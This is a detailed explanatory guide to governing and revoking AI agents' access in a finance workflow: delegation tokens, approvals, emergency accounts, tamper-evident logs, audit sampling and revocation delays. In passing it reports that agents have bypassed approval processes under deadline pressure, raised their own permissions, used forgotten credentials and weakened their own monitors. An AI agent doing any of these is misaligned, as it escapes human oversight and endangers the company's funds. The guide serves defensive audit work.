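| Earlier actor | Invoice agent |
| Intended service | Supplier database |
| Permitted operation | Change supplier 4471's account to the one ending 3018 |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |

Under the standard, the database must not use earlier actors to decide whether to allow a request. If the company wants stricter rules for changes that an agent started, the access service has to apply them before issuing the token. The database should still log the earlier actor so an investigator can connect the change to the invoice agent.

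The auditor should inspect some real tokens, because a company can use Token Exchange and still let an agent impersonate a manager. If a request includes the manager's token but none for the agent, the new token cannot express delegation. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Two systems may therefore record the same agent differently, and the auditor may have to match the entries by hand.

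The "permitted operation" row uses another standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell). OAuth permissions are traditionally broad labels, such as "edit suppliers", but this standard defines a structured field that can describe something as specific as a €45 transfer to a named merchant. The authorisation server must refuse a request containing fields it does not recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error. A more tolerant server might ignore the misspelt field and issue a token without the limit.

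A request can still lead to more access than its author intended, because the values within an entry combine. Suppose one entry lists "read" and "change" as actions, and "address" and "bank details" as data. If the server grants the request, the holder can change both the address and the bank details. Separate entries for reading the address and changing the bank details would avoid this. Lodderstedt and colleagues also say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, so each service needs its own rules for deciding whether one is narrower than the other.

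Neither standard determines what the manager is allowed to delegate. A precise token also doesn't limit access if the database doesn't check the token's details. The auditor can test whether it does by presenting the token for supplier 4471 with a request to change supplier 4472, which the database should refuse.

### What makes an approval meaningful

A record that someone clicked "Allow" is weak evidence if the screen did not show what they were allowing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends showing the operation, its details and the sources that influenced it, with options to edit, narrow or refuse the request. A manager approving a change of bank details, for example, should see the old and new account numbers and the original email requesting it. The agent's summary is not enough, because a forged email that fooled the agent could also make its summary misleading.

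The agent must also be unable to produce the approval itself. For higher-risk requests, the practitioner's article in Biometric Update suggests a passkey tap or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present. The record should state what the person saw. The approval should expire if unused and work only once, even if the agent resends the request after a failed connection.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval, since an agent could otherwise classify its own request as routine.

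Asking for too many approvals can be as bad as asking for too few. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals flood someone's phone with sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. The manager can probably give proper attention to five changes of bank details a week, but not to the agent's 200 invoices as well. An auditor should be suspicious of approvals that take three seconds, or of a year without a refusal. With senior management's agreement, the auditor could also send the manager a request containing a wrong account number to see whether the manager notices.

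Even a strong digital signature proves only that someone used the manager's key. Proving that a person understood and intended a particular effect is an unsolved problem, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Limiting each approval to one specific change reduces the problem, because the manager has less to misunderstand.

### Emergency access and the agent's own permissions

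Companies often keep a powerful account, known as break-glass access, for when the normal route is unavailable. For example, the broker might be down when the company discovers a fraudster's bank account in a supplier's record, an hour before the next payments go out. Two people should have to release the break-glass credential, and every use should trigger an alert. Someone who was not involved should review each use by the next working day, and the company should then replace the credential. An enhancement to NIST's AC-2 control requires systems to remove or disable emergency accounts automatically after a set period.

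Only people should be able to use the emergency account. Fraudulent emails often claim to be urgent, and in the test described earlier, an agent tried to bypass the normal process after a tester mentioned a deadline. Emergency use should be rare enough for the auditor to examine every case. If there were no cases, the auditor can arrange a test to confirm that the account works and the alert goes off.

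Agents must never alter their own permissions, even in an emergency. It is fairly easy to stop an agent from editing its own role, but it might also join a more powerful group, edit the file that lists its tools, or start a sub-agent with more rights than its own. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The auditor should try each of these routes with the agent's own credentials in a test environment. Coding agents need particular care because the access rules may be in a repository they edit as part of their job.

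### What makes a log trustworthy

To investigate a payment made by an AI agent, a company may need records of the agent's tool calls and the decisions of the systems that received them. Microsoft calls a log of only the model's responses useless for forensics because it lacks this information. Its list of what to record includes the agent's identity, role and effective scope, the resource and action, any person the agent acted for, and the time. Entries for the same request need a shared reference number so that investigators can follow it through several systems. The log should also include refused requests, since they may be the first sign that something has gone wrong.

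Many organisations cannot connect these records to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

The best log of an agent's actions comes from the system that received its request. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. It recommends keeping records out of agents' reach and treating what an agent reports about itself as an unverified claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

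Administrators can also alter logs, so companies often use a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person cannot reach.

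A hash chain cannot reveal events that were never added to it. To find them, the auditor compares the database's log with the broker's and looks for changes that appear in only one.

The company must also keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs from the day the tip was sent.

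### Four kinds of audit test

The auditor starts with a test of design. If the procedure allowed the manager to call the phone number in the supplier's email, the design would fail, because a fraudster could answer. Testing a sample of those calls would then be pointless.

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one real change from the email to the database entry and asks each person involved to show what they did. This often reveals steps missing from the written procedure. For example, a colleague may approve changes from the manager's account during holidays.

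Next, the auditor examines a sample of changes from the whole period. For some or all of them, the auditor also repeats the control independently, which is called reperformance. Here, the auditor could submit the recorded request to the policy check in a test environment that uses the same rules, then compare the decisions. Giving the agent the original email again would be a poor substitute, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

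These tests produce evidence of varying strength, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account of its actions | Where to start looking | It may be false |
| Policy document | What the company intended | People and systems may not follow it |
| Interview | How staff think the control works | Staff may be mistaken or leave things out |
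| Screenshot | One setting at one moment | The company chose the setting and the moment |
| System-generated records | What happened throughout the period | The extract given to the auditor may be incomplete |
| The auditor's own test | How the system really responds | It covers only the time of the test |

The PCAOB's standard for auditing internal control similarly ranks questions to staff as the weakest evidence and reperformance as the strongest, with observation and inspection of documents in between. This order is only a guide. A test in September cannot show what happened in June, so the auditor also needs good records. To rely on an extract from those records, the auditor should watch someone produce it, or at least check the query and the number of entries.

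### How many changes to test

Suppose the database's log shows 264 changes to bank details in a year, 260 made through the broker and four under emergency access. The auditor tests all four emergency changes and a random sample of the others. The sample should come from the database's log, not the list of approvals, because a change that nobody approved would not be on that list.

To choose a sample size, the auditor first decides what rate of failure would be too high. If 5% of changes had skipped a control, each randomly chosen change would have a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 45 changes in a sample would look fine is then:

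**0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10**

An auditor who finds no exceptions in a sample of 45 changes can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* uses the same figures, and allows one exception in a sample of 78. For 95% confidence, the auditor would need to find no exceptions in a sample of 59. Controls that operate less often need smaller samples. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide to audit sampling suggests two items for a quarterly control, such as the finance manager's access review, and five to nine for a weekly one.

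These samples suit controls that depend on people, such as the manager's phone call, because someone may do it properly one day and forget the next. An automated control that applies a fixed rule should treat identical requests the same way, so the auditor can test one request of each relevant kind, such as one the rule should allow and one it should refuse.

This shortcut works only if the rule, the software and its settings stayed the same throughout the period. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control without repeating it, but they have to verify that the control has not changed and obtain evidence that the company properly controls program changes, access to programs and computer operations.

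If a language model makes the decision, the auditor should not treat the control as automated in this sense. Sharma and colleagues found that protective systems using models did not always make the same decisions given identical input. A sample like the one used for a human control would be more appropriate, with a separate sample after any change of model.

### A completed test sheet

This is how the sheet might look for the 260 changes made through the broker.

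| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | The manager phones the supplier and approves each change; the credential expires within five minutes |
| Period | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 |
| Population | 260 changes from the database's log, matched to the broker's log |
| Sample | 45 changes, chosen at random |
| Approval came before the change | 45 of 45 |
| Account entered matches account approved | 45 of 45 |
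| Phone records show a call to the number on file | 45 of 45 |
| Credential expired within five minutes | 44 of 45 |
| Exception | On 4 June, a credential remained valid for 24 hours |
| Cause | An administrator raised the limit on 3 June to clear a backlog and restored it on 11 June, without approval |
| Extent | Nine changes, all made from 3 to 11 June |
| Effect | No sign in the database's log that anyone used the nine credentials again |
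| Conclusion | Approval was effective all year; expiry was not effective from 3 to 11 June |

The company had given the auditor a genuine screenshot showing a five-minute limit, but it was from September and was not evidence about June. Because expiry is automated, the auditor could have tested it on a single change, but that change would have had only a 3% chance of falling in the nine-day period (9 of 260 changes). The sample of 45 had about an 82% chance of including at least one of those nine changes. The history of the setting would have shown the problem without sampling, so the auditor should have asked for it first.

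Because the exception had a known cause and was not a random lapse, the auditor examines all nine changes and searches the full year's history for any other changes to the setting. If the cause were unknown, the auditor might extend the sample to 78 and accept the control if no more exceptions appeared. Here, adding changes from other months would only make the exception look less important.

The immediate risk was small, because each credential could only set one supplier's account to the number the manager had already approved. The more serious finding is that one administrator could weaken a security setting without anyone else's approval. That administrator might also be able to change the policy rules, so the auditor should find out what else their access allows.

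The company could respond by requiring a second person to approve changes to the setting and adding an automatic alert whenever it changes. The auditor would then test the new control by having an administrator try to change the limit alone. Even if the system blocks the change, the June exception stays in the report because the fix does not alter what happened during the audit period.

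## What happens, step by step, when access is withdrawn?

A credential that can make one change and expires after five minutes rarely needs revoking, but most of the invoice agent's access lasts much longer. To end it early, somebody has to notice that it should end, decide to withdraw it and change a setting. That change then has to reach every service that would otherwise accept the agent's requests, which takes seconds for some credentials and hours for others.

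### What should trigger a withdrawal

The company should decide in advance which events end an agent's access, because no personnel process will do it.

| Trigger | Example | What the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A task ends | The agent finishes a batch of invoices | Any permissions granted for that batch |
| The owner changes | The accounts payable manager moves to another department | Everything, unless a new owner accepts the agent |
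| Someone loses a credential | The API key turns up in a public code repository | That key, and any credentials a thief created with it |
| The agent misbehaves | It pays one invoice 40 times | Everything, including its sub-agents' access |
| The agent retires | The company buys a different invoicing product | Everything, and then the identity itself |

Retirement is easy to miss because an idle agent causes no errors and nobody complains about it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to company systems. A change of owner can go unnoticed for the same reason. Delinea (2026), an identity security company, surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders in the United States and Britain and says that a "sizable share" of those using AI had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed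 them left. Its announcement gives no figure.

The same company also surveyed IT and security leaders and other employees about AI tools' access to company data. Delinea (2026) reports that 87% of organisations saw an AI tool access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule, some left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect their tools.

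Delinea sells software for controlling this kind of access, so it benefits from a high figure. The 42% could also include organisations that remove access promptly by hand. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that organisations often lack automatic removal than that 42% of them have agents with leftover access.

The survey also suggests that organisations can be slow to detect misbehaviour, a delay that revocation time does not include. Respondents often took a day or longer to detect the most recent case of an AI tool accessing data outside its intended scope, and fewer than one in five detected it as it happened.

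### Suspending an identity or deleting it

Suspending an identity, which many products call disabling, stops it from signing in or obtaining new tokens but keeps the account, its permissions and its history. Deleting it also removes the account. In an emergency, the company should normally suspend first, because investigators will want to see which roles and groups the agent had, and because the alarm may be false.

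Even a suspension takes time to reverse. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables an account soon after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and its email service, Exchange Online, takes 35 to 40. If the invoice mailbox were in Exchange Online, a false alarm could keep the agent from working for most of an hour.

Deletion can make an investigation harder. The security company Aikido found that Google's usage graph puts requests made with any deleted key under a single label, "apikey:UNKNOWN" (Leon, 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). An investigator cannot tell from that label whether a thief is still trying the invoice agent's old key or a forgotten program is using a different deleted key. Google also lets customers restore deleted keys, so an auditor should ask who can restore them.

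When a company retires an agent, it should first revoke each credential listed in the register and remove the agent's permissions, then delete the account. If it deletes the account first, it may lose the easiest way of finding what else the agent held.

Suspending or deleting an account in the identity provider has no effect on a service that is not notified of the change. Google Cloud advises customers whose staff sign in through another company's identity provider to pass on suspensions and deletions, so that a person suspended in that provider also loses access to Google Cloud. The invoice agent's API key would still work after either action, because the supplier database does not check with the identity provider.

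### Access tokens

When an administrator suspends the invoice agent's identity, the issuer (the server that supplies the agent's access tokens) stops issuing new ones. The agent still has its last token, and whether each service accepts it depends on how that service checks tokens.

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they carry their own permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. The payment service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, reads the contents and decides whether to allow the request without contacting the issuer. If it makes no other check, it will accept the token until it expires, even if the agent's account has been disabled.

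Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security company ERNW, puts this gap at up to 90 minutes in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. Microsoft's default token lasts an hour. Microsoft says Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, could take up to an hour to respond to the deletion of a user's account because it waited for the existing token to expire. These are upper limits. Insinuator describes earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which some ordinary tokens stopped working sooner after an administrator disabled or deleted the account.

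The alternative is a reference token, a string that means nothing by itself. A service that receives one must check with the issuer what the token allows. OAuth's standard method for this is called introspection. Once the administrator has suspended the agent, the issuer can report the token as inactive, and the service refuses the request. A service can also use introspection for self-contained tokens if the issuer supports it.

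OAuth has a separate standard for revocation, which a program uses to tell the issuer to cancel a token. The request goes only to the issuer, so if the payment service never checks tokens with the issuer, it will go on accepting the cancelled one. A log entry showing a successful revocation request is therefore evidence only about the issuer's records, and the payment service may still accept the token.

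Entra ID supports neither standard. According to Insinuator, Microsoft left out introspection because an extra round trip for every request adds too much overhead and does not scale.

In NIST's draft IR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) write that immediate and global revocation is not always possible when services do not keep track of the tokens they accept. Cutting off every access token belonging to one user can be extremely complicated, if not technically impossible. They recommend that access tokens last no more than one hour, and less where the risk is higher, and that cloud providers let customers choose how long tokens last.

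The draft also requires cloud providers to tell their federal agency customers how far revocation reaches and what methods it uses. Any customer's auditor could usefully request that document. Galluzzo and Regenscheid took comments until 30 January 2026, so an auditor should check the wording against any final version before citing it.

The draft points to two further proposals. With a Token Status List, the issuer publishes a list showing which tokens are still valid, and services download it from time to time. Global Token Revocation provides a standard way to ask an issuer to cancel everything it has issued for one user. Insinuator notes that an earlier proposal for a list of revoked tokens expired without becoming a standard.

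Services that do check tokens with the issuer often store the result for a while, in a cache, to avoid repeating the check. With a one-minute cache, a service can accept a token for up to a minute after the issuer has revoked it. These delays add up when one service relies on another's cached result. If a gateway caches the issuer's result for one minute, and the payment service behind it caches the gateway's result for five, the agent could keep using the payment service for up to six minutes after revocation. An auditor who asks only about the gateway would record a delay of only one minute.

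### Refresh tokens, API keys and certificates

A refresh token is easier to stop because the agent presents it only to the issuer, which can refuse it the next time the agent tries to use it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend the arrangement partly because it lets a provider interrupt the supply of access tokens without having to make every one of them revocable. Access tokens the agent already has are unaffected.

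The danger is that someone steals a copy of the refresh token without anyone noticing. Flanagan (2024), in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, recommends replacing the token each time it is used and tying it to one device or program. Replacement also makes theft easier to detect, because if a thief uses the token first, the invoice agent will later present one that the issuer has already retired. The issuer can treat that as a sign of theft and cancel both the agent's token and the thief's.

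An API key may keep working after someone deletes it. Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until the key had failed for several minutes. He repeated this ten times. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google told users on its deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

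Access did not decline steadily either. Google's servers receive the deletion at different times, so the result of any one request depends partly on which server handles it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In the second trial, an administrator who tried the key once at that point would have had a 95% chance of being refused, even though some servers still accepted it. Leon advises treating the deletion of such a key as a 30-minute operation.

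Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner. A newer type of key for Gemini models took about a minute and service account keys took about five seconds, so Google's size did not make the long delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so current delays may be shorter.

A delay of a few seconds can matter when a credential can be used to create others. Leon cites earlier research on Amazon's cloud, where someone with a deleted access key could create new credentials during a four-second delay. Revoking the original key would not remove those, so the company also has to look for anything created just before or after the deletion.

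A certificate may not expire for months. To revoke it sooner, the authority that issued it adds it to a published list of revoked certificates or reports it as revoked when a service queries its status. A service that checks neither will accept the certificate until it expires, and a service that downloads the list once a day may accept it for up to a day after it is revoked. If the service keeps its own list of accepted certificates, removing the agent's entry is usually quicker.

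The company can also withdraw the key that the issuer uses to sign tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe how an issuer removes the matching public key from its published set, so that services no longer trust anything signed with the withdrawn key. Once each service has fetched the new set, self-contained tokens signed with that key stop working, even if they have not expired. This includes the tokens of every other agent and employee that were signed with the same key. Withdrawing the key is therefore proportionate if someone has stolen it, but not if one invoice agent has gone wrong.

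### Roles and groups

An administrator can keep an agent's identity but remove permissions from it, for example so that the agent can still read invoices but no longer pay them. In cloud services, such changes also take time to spread. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes, and potentially seven minutes or longer. A change to a group typically takes several minutes, but potentially hours or longer. Changes to nested groups are generally slower, and removing a member generally takes longer than adding one.

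Because of that difference, a rule that directly denies the invoice agent permission to approve suppliers would probably take effect sooner in Google's cloud than removing the agent from the "finance staff" group. The administrator can add the rule first, then make the tidier change of removing the agent from the group.

Microsoft warns that changes to groups and sign-in policies can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online. Improvements have cut the delay for some policy updates to two hours. In urgent cases, Microsoft tells administrators to revoke all of the user's refresh tokens or end the user's sessions, which makes services that support this recheck the user's access much sooner.

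### Notifying services when something changes

Introspection requires each service to keep checking whether a token is still valid. The issuer could instead notify the services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a common way to notify each other of security events, such as a compromised account or a changed password. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers events that should affect access already in use, and Microsoft based its own continuous access evaluation system on that profile.

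In Microsoft's version, the program requesting a token first declares that it can handle the refusal of an unexpired token. If an administrator later revokes the user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to the service. The service checks the next request against the events it has received, refuses the request, and sends the program back to Entra ID for a new token. Entra ID then reassesses the user and can refuse to issue one.

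Microsoft aims to withdraw access in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW tested this by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the tokens. Rules about network location took effect immediately in every test. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the figures are a rough guide.

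The system's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own resources and found that 33 of those resources (about 4.5%) supported the system. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Azure Storage showed no sign of support. Other companies cannot currently add their own services directly. Support also depends on the program requesting the right kind of token, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly requested the ordinary kind. Someone with a stolen refresh token could deliberately request an ordinary token too, unless the company had tied the refresh token to a device.

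Microsoft's list of events includes disabling a user's account and revoking a user's refresh tokens, but not removing a role or group. The list is also written about users, and a company may have registered its invoice agent as an application. An auditor should therefore ask whether the events apply to the agent's type of account, even if the company says it has continuous access evaluation. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend considering shared signals, but note that their value depends on which signals arrive, how quickly they arrive and how accurate they are.

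The published and measured delays vary from seconds to a day.

| Change | Provider's own figure | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: delete a user, where the service waits for expiry | Up to an hour in Azure DevOps | – |
| Microsoft: disable a user, where the service receives events | Near real time, up to 15 minutes | Seconds to about 5 minutes (Insinuator) |
| Microsoft: change a group or sign-in policy | Up to a day; 2 hours for some policy updates | – |
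| Google Cloud: change an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | – |
| Google Cloud: remove a member from a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | – |
| Google: delete an API key | Immediate, according to the deletion screen | About 8 to 23 minutes (Leon) |
| Google: delete a service-account key | – | About 5 seconds (Leon) |

Providers' figures for the delay often describe a typical case or a target, and "or longer" sets no upper limit. Independent measurements show what happened on particular days. Neither is a guarantee that the company could pass on to its own customers.

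### The invoice agent, from 10:00

At 10:00, the accounts payable manager sees that the invoice agent is paying invoices twice and calls an administrator to withdraw its access. At 10:01, the agent's access token is about to expire, so the agent uses its refresh token to get a new access token, which lasts 60 minutes. The administrator disables the agent's identity at 10:02.

| Time | Event | Service that checks only expiry | Service that asks the issuer, with a one-minute cache | Supplier database, using the API key |
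|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Manager decides | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10:01 | Agent obtains a new token | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10:02 | Administrator disables the identity | Accepts | May accept from its cache | Accepts |
| 10:03 | Last cached answer expires | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 11:01 | Token expires | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

If the payment service checks only the signature and expiry time, the revocation time for that service is:

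**11:01 − 10:00 = 61 minutes**

The administrator acted within two minutes, but the agent could still release payments for another 59 minutes. In the worst case, the agent would have renewed its token just before 10:02, and the token would have lasted until almost 11:02. Some services also accept tokens for a few minutes after they expire, to allow for differences between clocks.

If the payment service asks the issuer instead, the last favourable answer it could have stored dates from just before 10:02, and it discards that answer a minute later:

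**10:03 − 10:00 = 3 minutes**

The phone call and the administrator's work take two of those three minutes. A shorter cache could save at most one minute, so the company would do better to let the manager suspend the agent without calling anyone.

None of this affects the API key. Suppose the administrator finds it in the register at 10:20 and deletes it. If the supplier database were as slow as Google was in Leon's longest trial, it would accept the key until about 10:43. The company's overall revocation time would be 43 minutes, even with live checks on the token. If the key were missing from the register, there would be no end time to calculate.

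These times apply only to what each service accepts from the agent. Queued payments and work already passed to a sub-agent may continue after these times.

### Short tokens or live checks

The company could reduce the 61 minutes by shortening the token's lifetime or by having the service check the token with the issuer. If the last token had been valid for five minutes, it would have expired at 10:06, and revocation would have taken six minutes without any change to the payment service. Short-lived tokens work with any service that enforces expiry times, so they are the easier option when the service belongs to someone else.

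They also mean more requests to the issuer. Suppose an agent makes ten requests a minute to one service throughout the day.

| Arrangement | Longest delay after the identity is disabled | Requests to the issuer per hour | If the issuer is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, expiry only | 60 minutes | 1 | The agent works until its token expires |
| 5-minute token, expiry only | 5 minutes | 12 | The agent stops within 5 minutes |
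| 60-minute token, live check on each request | Almost none | 601 | The service must refuse everything or accept unchecked tokens |
| 60-minute token, live check with a one-minute cache | 1 minute | About 61 | The same choice, once the cached answer expires |
| 60-minute token, with events sent to the service | However long the event takes | 1 | The agent works until its token expires, and new events may not arrive |

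With 1,000 such agents, uncached live checks would total 600,000 an hour, or about 167 a second. A one-minute cache would cut that to about 17 a second. Many companies could handle either rate, but Microsoft's objection makes sense for a provider that serves a large share of the world's offices. Microsoft also tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable and worse to use, without removing the risk.

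The company should decide in advance what the payment service does if an outage stops it from reaching the issuer. The service can refuse every request, which also stops legitimate payments, or it can accept tokens without checking them. If it accepts them unchecked, revocation does not work during the outage, and an attacker who can cause an outage can keep using a revoked token. Refusing is clearly better for payments, because paying a supplier an hour late usually does very little harm. Less caution is needed for requests such as reading a bank-holiday calendar.

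Sending events to services avoids most of the load, and Microsoft uses this to justify much longer tokens, which can last up to 28 hours where programs and services support continuous access evaluation. Microsoft argues that fewer renewals make its Power Platform services more resilient. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, adds a security argument for the long token, calling a short token that can end only at renewal "the weaker deal".

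That is right when somebody notices the problem and the event reaches the service, because access then ends within minutes instead of up to an hour later. But if nobody notices a theft, there may be no event to send. A thief who copied only the token could then use it all day if it lasted 28 hours, instead of losing access within the hour. This is a realistic concern because many of Delinea's respondents needed a day or longer to detect an AI tool's out-of-scope access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also doubts that longer tokens are necessarily good, since Microsoft's reasoning depends on applications supporting live revocation.

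In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 supporting resources issued the longest tokens. A company can also shorten their lifetime to the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in. This setting keeps the live events and limits the damage when no event arrives, so it seems the better default for an agent that handles money.

The company can use different arrangements for different actions. The invoice agent handles about 200 invoices a week, so checking every payment with the issuer, without a cache, would add about 200 requests a week. Load is hardly a reason to skip the check for an action that is both rare and dangerous. Reading the mailbox happens far more often and does less harm, so a token that lasts five or ten minutes may be enough there. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering single-use access tokens, which would let a misbehaving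 agent make at most one more payment for each unused token it already held.

None of these arrangements helps with the supplier database while it accepts a fixed key. The company could change the database to accept the agent's access tokens instead, or put a gateway in front of it that accepts them and keep the key where the agent cannot read it. Disabling the agent's identity would then also cut off its access to the supplier records, without anyone having to remember to revoke a separate key.

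## Why can an agent keep acting after its access is revoked?

At 09:50, ten minutes before the accounts payable manager noticed the double payments, the invoice agent submitted a batch of 30 payments, 12 of them duplicates. The payment service checked the agent's access token, accepted the batch and passed it to the bank. By 10:43, every service was refusing the agent's credentials. But the bank deals with the payment service's own account and never received the agent's credentials, so it still sent all 30 payments at 14:00.

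Nothing has malfunctioned, because revocation only stops services from accepting new requests, and the payment service had already accepted this one. The company could truthfully report a revocation time of 43 minutes and still lose money four hours after the manager's decision.

### What outlives the credential

The batch is one of several things the invoice agent might leave behind.

| What remains | Example | What would stop it |
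|---|---|---|
| Queued job | Fifteen invoices wait for a separate program to pay them | Remove the jobs, or make the program check the agent's approval before each payment |
| Scheduled task | A scheduler pays leftover invoices every Friday under its own account | Delete the schedule |
| Sub-agent | The sub-agent reads supplier records with its own token | Revoke that token too |
| Accepted operation | The bank holds the batch of 30 payments | Cancel the batch before 14:00 |
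| Copied data | The sub-agent has saved suppliers' bank details in a file | Delete the file and look for other copies |

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revocation blocks requests the agent has not yet sent, but once the agent has sent a request, only the service carrying it out can stop it.

If a payment service never replied to an agent's request, revoking the agent's access stops it from trying again, but the first attempt may have succeeded. Someone has to check with the payment service before a clerk pays the invoice by hand. Duplicate detection may not catch a second payment, because it usually relies on both requests having the same identifier. A clerk's payment would have a different identifier, and so might payments from a replacement agent that split the invoice in two.

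The interval between accepting a request and carrying it out can also be very short. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Kafka, a system that passes records between programs. The test paused a write request just after Kafka authorised it, then deleted the permission and waited for every server to apply the deletion. When the request resumed, Kafka still added the record. NATS, another messaging system, could report no stored or pending messages while work it had already handed out could still publish new ones.

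Santos-Grueiro first modelled the Kafka revocation as complete once every server had applied it, and found the mistake only by running the test. The solution was a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. It worked for one kind of write in a test deployment with a fixed set of servers. Santos-Grueiro selected the examples for variety, so the study does not show how often the problem occurs.

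### Why the usual signs of stopping mislead

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent later effects. After using such a control, administrators often look for other signs that the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why three common signs are not enough.

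An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service received the request and may have tried to act on it. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as cooperative, because remote work may already have gone too far to stop.

A process exit shows only that one program has ended on one machine. The scheduler, the queue and the sub-agent run elsewhere and can keep running without it.

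Revoking a token invalidates that token, but other credentials the agent obtained with it may still work. Work that checks the token only at the start, such as the bank's batch, also continues.

For the invoice agent, all three signs could be present at 10:43, with the 12 duplicate payments still waiting at the bank.

### Withdrawing authority at its root

Zhu and Wang propose starting from the original approval, which they call the authorisation root. For the invoice agent, this could be the finance director's decision to let it pay small invoices. The agent's permissions, its sub-agent's permissions and the queued jobs all derive from that decision.

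The company first records that the current version of the approval has ended. After that, nobody can use that version to issue, delegate or extend access. The record also includes a fixed list of the services and channels the agent's work could have reached, and the messages already in transit between them.

This does not stop a job that already has authority, so each place where an effect can occur also needs a fence, which is a check that refuses any action depending on the withdrawn approval. The payment service, the supplier database and the program that pays queued invoices each need one. These services will not all install their fences at the same moment, so one may accept a request after the company has withdrawn the approval but before its own fence is in place. The design allows for this but requires a receipt that identifies the operation and proves that the service accepted it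 before its fence was in place.

A payment may still be in transit when the queue and the payment service both correctly show no jobs, because the queue has just sent its last job and the payment service hasn't received it yet. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and the coordinator matches every message sent with exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence blocked it, or it expired. Comparing totals could miss errors because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

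The coordinator then reaches one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The withdrawn approval can no longer authorise anything new, and receipts account for everything accepted earlier | Every fence is in place and every message has an outcome |
| Not quiescent | There is evidence of unfinished work or a missing outcome | One invoice is still in the queue |
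| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The scheduler's vendor offers no way to list its tasks |

Waiting longer never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". If a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, "indeterminate" is the only sound verdict, because the service would look the same from outside whether or not it held a delayed payment. An auditor should record that verdict even if the supplier gives an assurance that "the agent has been stopped".

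An approval can also be "quiescent" while payments made under it are still pending. The payment service accepted the batch at 09:50, before any fence existed. If the bank doesn't check the approval again, the batch counts as already committed. The coordinator could then list it on a receipt and correctly declare the approval quiescent under the definition, even though the duplicates will still go out at 14:00. A fence at the bank, applied just before it releases the money, would stop them. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect the "effect frontier", and a company should place its fences as close to that point as its suppliers allow. Few companies can install a fence inside their bank, so in practice someone has to cancel the batch.

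### Letting independently approved work continue

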